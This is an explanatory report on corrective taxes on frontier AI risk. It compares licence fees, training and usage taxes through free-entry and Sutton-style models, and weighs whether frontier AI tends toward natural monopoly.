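# Corrective taxes on AI risk, barriers to entry, and whether fewer developers means safer AI

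## Corrective taxes on AI risk and the question of market entry

A corrective tax is meant to make an actor pay for the harm or risk it imposes on others. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who set out the reasoning in 1920. Examples include taxes on tobacco, fuel and carbon emissions. Some legal scholars and economists now discuss similar taxes for artificial intelligence, particularly for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train general-purpose models at or very near the highest current capability.

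A corrective tax on AI risk is meant to change how developers behave. It might also reduce the number of developers, since a charge that an established company can easily absorb may keep a new one out. Opponents of AI taxes often object to this effect, but it is less clear whether someone worried mainly about safety should object to it.

### External costs and corrective taxes

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and aren't paid for it. Suppose a developer expects to earn $80 million by releasing a new model, and the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, so the release leaves society $20 million worse off on average, but the developer gains $80 million and goes ahead.

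Suppose also that the developer could spend $30 million on testing, which would cut the chance of the accident to one in ten thousand and the expected damage to $10 million. Without a tax, testing lowers its profit to $50 million. If the government taxes each release by its expected damage, the developer loses $20 million if it releases without testing and makes $40 million if it tests first, so it pays for the tests.

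*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, by the economist Albrecht (2026), states the general rule that the best corrective tax on an activity equals its marginal external damage, the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. The example works because the charge falls when the risk falls. A flat charge of $100 million per release would stop the tested model along with the untested one. A tax on computing power would give the developer a reason to use fewer chips but no reason to test. Since nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI accident nearly this precisely, a real tax has to be based on something easier to measure, and the choice of this tax base determines much of the tax's effect.

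Albrecht himself doubts that a tax on computing power should be above zero, because computing may also have external benefits. Chipmakers learn from each generation of chips, and users in other industries build inventions on top of cheap computing. The correct policy could then be a subsidy, although he is sceptical of arguments from external effects in general. The objection is strongest against a tax on all computing, most of which has nothing to do with frontier models. A tax on only the most capable models avoids much of the objection, but legislators would have to define which models it covers. Albrecht expects any definition to be either so narrow that firms avoid it by relabelling or so broad that it covers everything with a processor.

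### Why training is a fixed cost

A developer makes a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well and can carry out tasks. Training runs have grown quickly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 240 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that of Meta's later Llama 3 at 15 trillion, about sixty times as much. A frontier training run is one among the largest anyone is attempting at the time.

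Each reply from the finished model uses a little chip time and electricity, so answering twice as many queries costs roughly twice as much. The training run, by contrast, is a fixed cost: it costs the same whether the model serves a thousand people or a hundred million. A $1 billion run adds a dollar to the average cost per reply if the developer sells a billion replies, and one cent if it sells a hundred billion. Large developers therefore have an advantage over small ones even without a tax.

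Much of this spending is also a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. The cost of chips is only partly sunk, since their owner can sell them or rent them out, but a trained model that rivals have overtaken is worth very little to anyone else. Economists call a sunk cost endogenous when firms choose its size and compete by spending more to offer a better product. Training budgets fit that description well.

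### Concentration and barriers to entry

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares. Ten firms with 10 percent each give an index of 1,000, four firms with 25 percent each give 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index describes a market at one moment, not whether a new firm could enter it. Economists study entry by looking at barriers to it, though they have never fully agreed on how to define a barrier.

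In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as anything that lets established firms keep their prices above cost for a long time without drawing in new competitors. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), defined it as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in the industry do not bear.

Bain's and Stigler's definitions differ on whether a tax that everyone pays, such as an annual licence of $50 million for every frontier developer, is a barrier to entry. Under Stigler's definition it is not, because new and established firms pay the same amount. Under Bain's it may well be, because a new firm must win enough customers to cover the licence on top of its training costs. If the market has room for fewer firms of that size, the established firms can charge more without attracting a rival. A government therefore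 needs Bain's test if it cares about the number of developers, and Stigler's if it cares about treating firms equally.

If a tax on training begins after established firms have trained the models they sell, a newcomer's first model is taxed and theirs are not, so the tax is a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition too. For AI, the most useful meaning of the term lies between the two definitions and covers any cost or obstacle that new firms face and established firms do not face, or no longer face.

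### What an AI tax could fall on

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American local, state and federal governments, from a water fee on data centres to a surcharge on employers who replace workers. Five kinds of tax matter most for the entry of new developers.

| Tax | What sets the amount due | Does the bill grow with the developer's sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | A flat sum per firm or per model | No |
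| Training tax | Computing power or money spent on training | No; it grows with the size of the training run |
| Tax on the stock of chips | The number or value of chips owned | Indirectly, since serving more customers takes more chips |
| Usage tax | Units of AI service sold, for example tokens | Yes |
| Levy on data-centre receipts | Revenue of the company that operates the data centre | Partly; it also covers capacity rented for training |

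"Compute tax" is a loose term for any tax on computing power, whether on chips, data centres, training or rented capacity. Ramzanali's list includes several of these and a token tax, but no licence fee or tax on training. Those two come closest to a charge on developing a frontier model, which is the activity that most worries people concerned about AI risk.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in the Brookings Institution working paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide compute taxes into taxes on a stock and taxes on a flow. The stock is the hardware that exists at a given time, and a tax on owning it is a tax on capital, like a tax on factories. The flow is the service the hardware yields, such as the tokens a chatbot produces in a month. A tax on tokens that consumers buy works like a sales tax.

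Their advice follows from the standard result in public finance that a government raising revenue should avoid taxing what businesses use in production, because doing so makes everything downstream more expensive. They would tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt purchases by businesses. They would mostly reserve hardware taxes for a hypothetical later economy in which AI systems consume a large share of resources. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares taxing compute now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

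This advice does not carry over to a corrective tax. Korinek and Lockwood state that they consider taxes only as a way of raising revenue, and leave aside their use against social harms and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). In their summary of tax theory, they recommend taxing activities that harm others. They also recommend exempting AI development from compute taxes, which is sensible if the aim is to raise revenue without slowing investment. But a tax meant to price the danger of building more capable models would have to cover that development. Exempting business customers would also leave out AI agents used inside companies, where some of the more serious accidents could happen.

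The distinction between stock and flow also differs from the distinction between fixed and variable costs. A token tax and a training tax both fall on a flow of computing, but the token tax grows with each sale, while the developer owes the training tax before it has sold anything. That difference matters more to a new firm than whether a tax falls on owning chips or using them.

### Taxes aimed at risk and taxes aimed at revenue

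Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute costs and gains that fall unevenly, and to pay for government oversight. They count catastrophic risk among AI's possible external costs, along with higher electricity bills, lost jobs and several others, but few proposals target catastrophic risk.

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 *SMU Law Review* article by the University of Alabama law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, starts from a market failure. AI companies keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public carries the worst risks, and by the article's account, the companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Because American policymakers fear losing ground to China, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel look for measures that make safety research profitable without making other AI research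 unprofitable. They propose a tax credit for safety research and incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products. They would also recapture earlier tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe and spend the proceeds on public safety work.

An earlier draft from 2025 was stricter. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed it, the draft included escalating surcharges on companies that ran preventable safety risks, for instance by deploying systems that cause foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. The authors modelled these surcharges on Pigouvian taxes. They also conceded that there are no widely accepted measures of AI safety, so tax officials would struggle to tell real safety spending from cosmetic spending.

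Both versions tie money to conduct rather than taxing computing power, so they are closer to the worked example above than a charge per chip would be. The penalties add little to the cost of entry, because a company with no safety failures owes no surcharge. The credit, however, would favor profitable companies unless Congress makes it refundable. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn large profits. An ordinary income tax credit would immediately benefit the second group, but the first only in a later profitable year. The 25 percent credit for AI security research that ARI (2025), an American advocacy group, has proposed may favor profitable companies in the same way.

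Most AI taxes under discussion in 2026 are meant to raise revenue or address economic harms rather than to reduce accidents or misuse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on tokens at the point of sale to address unemployment, falling tax revenue and inequality. Drafts in the US Congress for taxes on data-centre receipts focus on revenue, displaced workers and energy prices. Opponents also focus on economic effects. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the think tank ITIF, makes four objections to a compute tax: its effects on productivity, investment moving abroad, the tax base and unemployment. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes a similar focus on lost jobs in other countries, with proposals too vague to show what they would tax.

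A revenue tax can reduce risk by accident if it slows training, and it can keep out new firms just as well as a corrective tax can. But its designers choose the rate and base to raise money, so there is no reason to expect either to reflect how much risk an activity creates.

Very few corrective taxes on AI have become law. The clearest enacted case is in Virginia, the world's largest hub for data centres, where legislators in June 2026 approved a temporary surtax of $0.011 on each kilowatt-hour that data centres consume. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the surtax lasts two years and can raise at most $600 million a year in total. A data centre drawing one gigawatt around the clock would owe about $96 million a year. The blog calls the surtax Pigouvian, and in a sense it is, since electricity use is a proxy for strain on the region.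 But the surtax does not depend on what a model can do, because a kilowatt-hour spent training a frontier system is taxed the same as one spent storing photographs. The same budget kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment that costs the state roughly three times the surtax's maximum revenue, so the industry as a whole still saves more than it pays.

Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a law firm's review from 20 November, found only draft legislation, introduced bills and a policy paper at the federal level. No tax meant to price the risk of frontier AI appears to be in force in the United States. The effect of such a tax on entry therefore has to be inferred from economic theory, the record of the AI market so far and other industries.

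### The two questions

Whether a corrective tax on AI risk reduces the entry of new frontier developers depends on the kind of tax and on how many developers there would be without it. If the cost of training would limit the number to a handful anyway, even a poorly designed tax may have little effect on entry.

Reduced entry could make AI development safer or more dangerous. With fewer rivals, developers might be less willing to sacrifice safety to get ahead on capabilities, and might find it easier to agree on precautions. But they might also escape scrutiny, because there would be fewer competitors to expose their mistakes and fewer alternatives for customers and governments to turn to.

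## Fixed fees and usage taxes: how each changes the number of firms

A licence fee and a usage tax can raise the same amount of money but leave different numbers of developers in the market. The fee increases the amount a developer must recover from sales before it makes a profit. The usage tax reduces what the developer keeps from each sale, though the developer can pass much of the tax on to its customers. Economists compare such charges using the free-entry condition, a rule for how many firms a market can support.

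### The free-entry condition

Firms keep entering a market until the next one could not cover its fixed cost. Let π(N) be what each of N identical firms earns from sales after paying its running costs, and let F be the fixed cost of entering. The market then holds N firms when

π(N) ≥ F and π(N + 1) < F.

Each firm normally earns less as more firms enter, because they share the customers and push the price down, so only one value of N meets both conditions. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) models entry in two stages. Firms first decide whether to pay the set-up cost, and those that pay then compete for customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models companies deciding how much of their work to automate, uses the same condition.

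A licence fee of L changes the test to π(N) ≥ F + L. A training tax at rate s changes it to π(N) ≥ F(1 + s), where F is now the training budget. A usage tax lowers π(N) and does not change F. Taxes on the stock of chips and levies on data-centre receipts both raise the fixed cost and lower π(N), since developers use the same hardware to train models and to serve customers.

The condition applies in the long run, when each developer has to decide whether to pay for another training run. In the short run, a developer that has already paid for its model will keep selling it as long as sales cover running costs.

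### An example with equal revenue

The figures in this example are the report's own and do not describe a real market. Identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses its output given what the others produce (Cournot competition). The price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 40 to supply, and each firm has a fixed cost of 90. In the standard solution, each of N firms sells 60/(N + 1) units, where 60 is the difference between 100 and 40. Each firm's margin per unit equals the number of units it sells, so its profit before the fixed cost is the square of that number.

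Five firms would each sell 10 units and earn 100, which covers the fixed cost of 90. Six firms would each sell about 8.6 units and earn about 73, too little to cover that cost. So without a tax, the market holds five firms.

A usage tax of 3 per unit cuts the gap from 60 to 57. Five firms now sell 9.5 units each and earn 90.25, just above the fixed cost of 90, and the tax raises 142.5. To raise the same amount from five firms with a flat fee, the government would have to charge each one 28.5. That would bring each firm's fixed cost to 118.5, but each earns only 100. One firm leaves, and the other four owe about 35.6 each. They sell 12 units each and earn 144, which covers the fixed cost and the fee.

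| | No tax | Usage tax of 3 per unit | Flat fee of 35.6 per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total output | 50 | 47.5 | 48 |
| Price | 50 | 52.5 | 52 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 142.5 | 142.5 |
| Profit left per firm | 10 | 0.25 | 18.4 |

The difference arises because firms pass part of the usage tax on to customers. The tax makes each unit more expensive to supply, so firms raise the price by 2.5, and each firm's earnings fall by only 9.75 although it pays 28.5 in tax. A flat fee does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so firms do not raise their prices and the whole fee comes out of profit. The price rises only after a firm has left. Customers end up paying about the same under either charge, and output is slightly higher under the fee.

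The choice of numbers makes the usage tax look slightly better, since a tax of 3.1 would also drive out the fifth firm. A more informative comparison is how much money each tax can raise before any firm leaves. The usage tax can raise about 146, while the flat fee can raise only 50, because each of the five firms has 10 to spare.

Even so, a usage tax does affect entry. Chen and Shieh (2009), in *The effects of specific commodity taxes on output and location*, restate a result by the economist Timothy Besley: with free entry and a straight demand line like the one above, a tax per unit reduces the number of firms without changing each firm's output. Besley's result allows fractional numbers of firms. If the example did too, there would be 5.3 firms without a tax, 5.0 with the usage tax and 4.4 with the flat fee. Averaged over many markets, then, a usage tax should also reduce the number of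 firms, though by less than a flat fee that raises the same money.

Losing the fifth firm may not make society worse off. Without a tax, going from four firms to five raises total output from 48 to 50. The two extra units are worth 22 more to customers than they cost to supply, but the fifth firm spends 90 to enter. It enters anyway because it earns 100, mostly from sales that the other four would otherwise have made.

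Mankiw and Whinston call this business stealing. They show that business stealing tends to bring in more firms than would be best for customers and producers combined when firms sell identical products above unit cost. In a market like the one in the example, seven firms enter where three would be best, and Mankiw and Whinston note that a licence fee would then increase total welfare. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) extends the result to firms whose unit costs fall somewhat as they grow.

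The argument is weaker when products differ, because a new firm adds variety and cannot capture the full value of that variety in its price. AI models differ in cost, style and the tasks they do well, so one cannot tell from this theory whether the market has too many developers. The theory does show that a drop in the number of firms is not enough to prove that a tax has done damage.

### Harm per training run and harm per use

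Some of the harm a developer might cause comes from training. A model could behave dangerously in the laboratory, or somebody could steal it, and each further training run adds to that risk even if the model never reaches a customer. Other harm grows with use, since a model that answers ten times as many requests gives fraudsters roughly ten times as many chances to get help from it.

Suppose each firm in the example trains one model and each training run causes expected harm of 30. Total expected harm is 150 without a tax. It stays at 150 under the usage tax, because all five firms still train, and falls to 120 under the flat fee, because only four do. In this case the fee reduces harm by reducing the number of firms, so a government that chose the usage tax to keep all five would not reduce the harm.

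Suppose instead that training is harmless and each unit sold causes harm of 3. Total harm without a tax is again 150. The usage tax reduces it to 142.5 and the flat fee to 144, so the two do about equally well on harm. But the flat fee also drives one developer out of the market, a side effect that a usage tax largely avoids.

Carlton and Loury (1980) make the general version of this argument for pollution in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*. In one of their examples, a steel furnace gives off some pollution whenever a firm starts it up, however much steel the firm then makes. A tax on each ton of steel cannot deal with that part of the harm, because the tax affects how many firms operate but not how much each one makes, and the government would need to control both.

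Carlton and Loury show that a unit tax is enough when harm depends only on the industry's total output. When harm also depends on the number of firms, the government needs a lump-sum charge or subsidy for each firm as well. It is a charge rather than a subsidy if average harm per unit falls as a firm grows, as it does when a training run carries the same danger whether the model has few users or many. A developer that causes harm through both training and use would face both a lump-sum charge and a unit tax. Their model assumes many small firms that cannot influence the price, unlike the market for frontier AI, but the distinction between the two instruments does not depend on that assumption.

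Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, replied that the government needs no separate entry charge if it taxes pollution instead of the product. A steel firm would then pay for its start-up smoke along with the rest of its smoke, and it would have a reason to install a filter, which a tax on steel does not provide. But the risk of a training run is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so the government would still have to choose between charging per run and charging per use.

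Even a tax on the harm itself can keep out too many firms if each entrant is large, as Spulber acknowledges. When each extra ton of pollution does more damage than the one before, a large firm taxed on all its tons at the damage done by the last one pays more than the harm it adds. Frontier developers are large, but the combined accident risk from separate training runs is close to the sum of their individual risks, so the tax would roughly match the harm each developer adds. If each run carried an independent 1 percent chance of causing the same disaster, five runs would carry a 4.9 percent chance, and the fifth would add almost as much as the first. The calculation would change if a new developer also made the existing ones less careful.

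Having fewer firms reduces the harm from training only if the number of training runs also falls. A flat fee per firm does not stop the survivors from training more models, or bigger ones. In the example, each survivor keeps 18.4 after paying the fee, up from 10 without it, so it has more to spend. A fee per model is better in this respect. Albrecht expects a tax on computing in the United States alone to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. Those runs would be just as dangerous to the rest of the world.

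Usage taxes are hard to apply to models that anyone can download. Much of the harm these models might do comes from use, but the use happens on other people's computers and the developer bills nobody for it. Irwin and colleagues, who favour a token tax, list companies that run such models on their own machines as an unsolved enforcement problem. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing close to the source when a harm is hard to reverse, and give the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards as an example. A government might therefore have to charge for training or release instead of use, even though this will make entry harder.

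### Audits, training compute and thresholds

A compulsory safety audit that costs the same for every model enters the free-entry condition just as a licence fee does, although the money goes to auditors instead of the government. An audit costing 35.6 would leave four firms in the example. But an audit can also make each model safer, so the case for it does not depend on having fewer models. If a frontier model is too dangerous to train or release without an audit, the audit is part of the cost of making the model, like the chips, and a firm that cannot pay for it should not make the model.

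The argument is less convincing when an audit mainly covers harm from use, such as bad medical advice. A developer with ten thousand users then pays as much as one with a hundred million, though the smaller developer causes far less of the harm. The government could avoid the effect on entry by paying for these audits itself, perhaps with revenue from a usage tax.

A tax per unit of training compute is fixed with respect to sales, although a developer that uses twice the computing power pays twice the tax. In the example, a 40 percent tax on the training budget of 90 comes to 36 per firm and leaves four firms, as the flat fee does.

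A licence fee and a compute tax have different effects when developers can choose the size of their training runs. The fee is the same for every run, whereas the tax gives every developer a reason to train on a smaller scale, and an entrant that does so pays less. If larger runs are more dangerous, the tax also reduces risk by making runs smaller. Since developers raise their training budgets to outdo one another, the tax might reduce those budgets more than it reduces the number of firms.

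However, compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Irwin and colleagues point out that a developer that learns to do the same work with half the computing operations would pay half as much tax on them. They are concerned with taxing the economic value of AI services, but the objection also applies to taxing risk, because training a model with fewer operations doesn't make it safer.

A tax that applies only above a compute threshold does not make entry harder for companies below it, such as those that build small models or adapt models made by others. It still adds a fixed cost for a company that wants to join the frontier, because a sensible threshold is below the compute used in a frontier training run.

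The tax owed just above a threshold depends on whether the tax applies to the whole training budget or only to the part above the threshold. Suppose the rate is 40 percent and the threshold is 80. If the tax applies to the whole budget, a developer owes nothing on a run costing 79 and 32.4 on one costing 81. If it applies only to the excess, the developer owes 0.4 on the run costing 81. Faivre and Cen warn that thresholds give firms a reason to restructure or to stay just below the cutoff. When the danger comes from large runs, a developer that stays below by training a weaker model is responding as intended. One that splits its work only on paper, or reaches the same capability with less compute, avoids the tax without reducing the risk.

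A threshold can also depend on a company's revenue, as Irwin and colleagues propose for their token tax to protect smaller firms. This works well for harm from use, since a company with few sales causes little of it, but poorly for harm from training, because a well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model and owe no tax if it sold nothing.

### Why the same tax weighs more on an entrant

The same tax bill can cost one firm more than another. Suppose an established developer and an entrant each owe $100 million in training tax on a model that will start earning money in two years.

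The established developer is profitable. If it can deduct the tax from its taxable profit, it saves $21 million at the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, so the tax costs it $79 million. If it can borrow at 6 percent a year, it has to recover about $89 million when the model goes on sale. The entrant has no profit to deduct the tax from, and its investors want, say, 20 percent a year, so it has to recover $144 million. If it is profitable by then and the law lets it use its earlier losses, the delayed deduction might bring that down to $123 million. If it fails before then, the deduction is worth nothing.

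The extra $34 million to $55 million is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's definition, although the law treats both companies alike. An entrant would be at a disadvantage even without the tax, because it has to pay for chips and engineers before it has revenue, and every additional dollar due at that stage increases the disadvantage.

Part of the higher rate that investors require from new firms is reasonable compensation for risk, because many of these firms fail. An entrant that fails has still paid its training tax, so the entrants that succeed must earn enough to make up for that loss, or investors will not fund later entrants. A developer that never finds customers pays very little under a usage tax.

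The effect of a usage tax on new developers also depends on how legislators write it. New developers often give their service away, or sell it below cost, to attract users. A fixed charge per token would apply to free replies too, so the entrant would owe tax on replies it wasn't paid for. The percentage surcharge on billed tokens that Irwin and colleagues describe would be zero on a free reply.

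Faivre and Cen argue that taxes burden small firms less than many other AI rules do, because every company already files tax returns but only large ones can afford a dedicated compliance team. This is plausible for paperwork, but filing the return would be a small part of the cost for a new frontier developer. Raising $100 million two years before its first sale would be harder.

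## Whether frontier AI would have few firms without any tax

In the example above, every firm faced a fixed cost of 90 that it could not change. AI developers, though, choose their training budgets and raise them to outdo one another, which makes these budgets endogenous sunk costs. When firms choose their fixed costs, a bigger market does not necessarily support more firms, and a tax can shrink their budgets without driving any of them out of the market.

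### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), compared two kinds of industry. Where technology sets the cost of entry, a larger market has room for more firms, and each firm's share can shrink towards zero. Where firms can improve their product or brand through sunk spending, a larger market makes that spending more profitable, so each firm spends more and the number of firms may not rise. Sutton's result is that concentration in the second kind of industry doesn't fall below a minimum level however large the market grows, though it can be higher. Economists who later tested the idea on other industries, including supermarkets, have mostly found such a minimum.

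The algebra and figures that follow are the report's own simplified version of the theory. Suppose customers spend a fixed total, M, on AI services, and each buys whichever model offers the most quality per dollar. N firms compete by choosing output, as in the earlier example. If N − 1 rivals have quality u and one firm has quality v, that firm earns, before paying for training,

M × [1 − 1/(1/(N − 1) + v/u)]².

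When all firms have the same quality, this comes to M/N². With M at $160 billion and four firms, each firm sells $40 billion of services and keeps a quarter of that, $10 billion, after running costs.

Now let training spending, F, rise as quality to the power g, so that 1 percent more quality costs g percent more training. A firm keeps raising its budget until the last improvement only just pays for itself. Starting from equal quality, a 1 percent improvement adds 1 percent of 2M(N − 1)²/N³ to a firm's earnings and 1 percent of gF to its costs. Firms therefore stop where

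gF = 2M(N − 1)²/N³.

Firms also enter until earnings only just cover training, which means F = M/N². Substituting this for F gives g = 2(N − 1)²/N, or

N + 1/N − 2 = g/2.

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market, M. If g is 4.5, the market holds four firms, because 4 + 0.25 − 2 = 2.25, which is half of g. Each spends $10 billion on training, the point at which a further 1 percent improvement would bring in as much as it costs, $450 million. If the market doubles to $320 billion, the same improvement brings in $900 million, so each of the four firms raises its budget to $20 billion, and no fifth firm enters. If a model still cost $10 billion, doubling the market would make room for five firms, and quadrupling it would make room for eight.

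In this model, the number of firms depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises, where quality means whatever makes customers willing to pay more for the same quantity of service. If doubling quality takes only twice the money (g = 1), firms spend so heavily to outdo each other that the market supports just two. If it takes about 23 times the money (g = 4.5), the market supports four. For the market to support ten, doubling quality must cost about 75,000 times as much. The value 4.5 is convenient because it gives a whole number of firms, but it is not an estimate for AI.

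### What a tax does when firms choose their budgets

A 25 percent tax on training makes quality more expensive, and the four firms respond by spending less on training. Each now spends $8 billion on training and $2 billion on the tax, which together use up the $10 billion it earns. No firm leaves, and the government collects $8 billion.

A licence fee that raises the same $8 billion does not change the cost of improving a model further, so it gives firms no reason to cut their training budgets. But the four firms only just break even and cannot all pay it, so one leaves. Each of the other three then has more customers to win with a better model, so it spends about $10.5 billion on training, plus $2.7 billion on the fee. A usage tax of 5 percent of sales also raises $8 billion, but all four firms stay, with slightly smaller budgets.

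| | No tax | Training tax of 25% | Usage tax of 5% | Licence fee of $2.7bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Training spending per firm | $10bn | $8bn | $9.5bn | $10.5bn |
| Total training spending | $40bn | $32bn | $38bn | $32bn |
| Tax revenue | 0 | $8bn | $8bn | $8bn |
| Profit left per firm | 0 | 0 | 0 | $4.6bn |
| Price of a unit of service (no tax = 100) | 100 | 100 | 105 | 113 |

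In the earlier example, the cost of a model was fixed, so a training tax drove out a firm just as a licence fee did. Here, developers can respond to the tax by training smaller models, and because their rivals do the same, none of them loses customers.

The training tax and the fee both cut total training spending to about $32 billion, but they may affect risk differently. The training tax leaves four models, each about 5 percent worse than without a tax, while the fee leaves three, each about 1 percent better. As before, the fee reduces risk more if every run is about equally dangerous, and the training tax reduces it more if danger rises steeply with capability.

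These results depend on several assumptions. The four firms made no profit before the tax, so any licence fee would have pushed one out. If the number of firms could be a fraction, the fee would leave about 3.6 firms spending a total of $37 billion, and the training tax would then reduce total training by more than the fee would. The results also assume that the tax covers all spending that improves quality. If it covers only computing power, developers will move money into researchers and data, and quality will fall by less.

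The result also requires that more money keeps buying better models at a steady rate. If returns to training dropped off sharply at some size, budgets would stop growing with the market, and a larger market would have room for more firms. The market holds fewer firms if rivals undercut each other until prices barely cover running costs, because each then earns less than M/N². It can hold more if customers have different tastes. The model also treats newcomers and established firms alike, so it leaves out the higher financing costs that make the same tax harder for an entrant to bear.

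### The argument that AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network would cost nearly as much as the first and add little. Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that machine learning is a natural monopoly. Training is a fixed cost, so the average cost per query falls as use grows. The first company in a market also collects customer data before anyone else can, which lets it improve its product and attract more customers.

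Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied similar reasoning to foundation models, large models that companies can adapt to many uses. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly and the market for less capable ones to stay competitive, because smaller models require less money and fewer scarce specialists. They also noted that a single producer would be most efficient in theory, since companies that train models for the same tasks duplicate each other's spending.

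A year later the market looked quite different. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the same two economists, Korinek and Vipra, counted 16 laboratories whose models had overtaken OpenAI's original GPT-4, which had led the field in 2023. The best models were close substitutes. When users compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58 percent of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs.

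Korinek and Vipra did not conclude that the danger of concentration had passed. Digital platforms such as search engines and social networks also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses, until most competitors gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors funded those losses because each hoped to own a survivor. Sutton's theory also implies that tough price competition between close substitutes reduces what each developer earns, and so the number that can pay for the next round of training.

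They write that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, while growing capabilities enlarge the market. They could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. In the simplified Sutton model, the two grow together because developers set their budgets according to the market they expect. The number of firms would then stay small and roughly constant rather than fall to one.

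The simple model also leaves out what Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with a better model can use it to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster than its rivals. The leader would then get more quality per dollar than its rivals, contrary to the assumption that all firms face the same costs. A large enough advantage could produce a monopoly even in a market that otherwise has room for four firms.

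### Whether training costs are low enough for many firms

In their law review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute both the natural monopoly diagnosis and the remedies that follow from it. They note that a 2024 RAND study of the same question and Korinek and Vipra's work, among other analyses, predate two changes they consider decisive: the success of cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the shift to a training method that depends less on user data.

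Goldstein and Salib conclude that training costs are small compared with the market and do not shut anyone out. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI about $100 million, and by some guesses GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. They put the cost of running the models for OpenAI's users at perhaps $5 billion and the company's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion.

On these figures, a single company serving all those users would spend $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and served half the users would spend $7 billion in total. One firm is cheaper than two however small the training cost is, so AI remains a natural monopoly by Goldstein and Salib's own definition. Their comparison with a ping-pong ball factory doesn't change this. Once a factory reaches capacity, a second firm can build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. But an AI developer that reaches capacity can add chips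 without training another model, while a second firm would have to pay for training as well.

Duplication that wastes a seventh of total spending is far less wasteful than a second water network, though, and Goldstein and Salib are right that a natural monopoly of this kind has room for a second firm and probably several more. The weak point is the figure for training. Korinek and Vipra note that published estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Salaries and failed projects add more. Goldstein and Salib write that frontier companies put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. Sutton's theory predicts this, since firms that compete on quality raise their spending until it uses up what the market pays them. The cost of one training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of staying at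 the frontier.

### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument concerns fast followers, companies that match the best models some months after their release at a fraction of the cost. Many publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a model released in late 2024 that was well ahead of GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model of the time. Critics replied that the figure omits the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but point out that OpenAI's published figure also omits its research, and that others can now repeat the V3 run for about the same money.

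They give two reasons to expect fast following to last. First, better methods halve the cost of training a model of given ability every eight months, according to an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute. Second, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a company can get close to the frontier with a much smaller budget than the leader's.

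Cheaper training does not by itself bring in more firms if it is cheaper for everyone. In the simplified model, halving the cost of every level of quality still leaves four firms, each spending $10 billion on better models. Slow returns to computing power make room for more firms, but not many. If doubling quality takes a thousand times the money, g is about 10 and the market has room for six firms. Test performance is also not the same as quality to customers, who may pay a great deal for a slightly more reliable model.

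Copying changes the result much more. Suppose a fifth firm could enter the $160 billion market with a model 90 percent as good as the leaders'. It would earn about $2.7 billion, but developing the model the way the leaders developed theirs would cost $6.2 billion, so it would stay out. If learning from the leaders' methods cuts that cost to a tenth, about $620 million, the firm enters and makes a profit of $2.1 billion. Each leader's earnings then fall from $10 billion to about $7.6 billion, which no longer covers its training costs, so in the next round the leaders spend less or one of them leaves.

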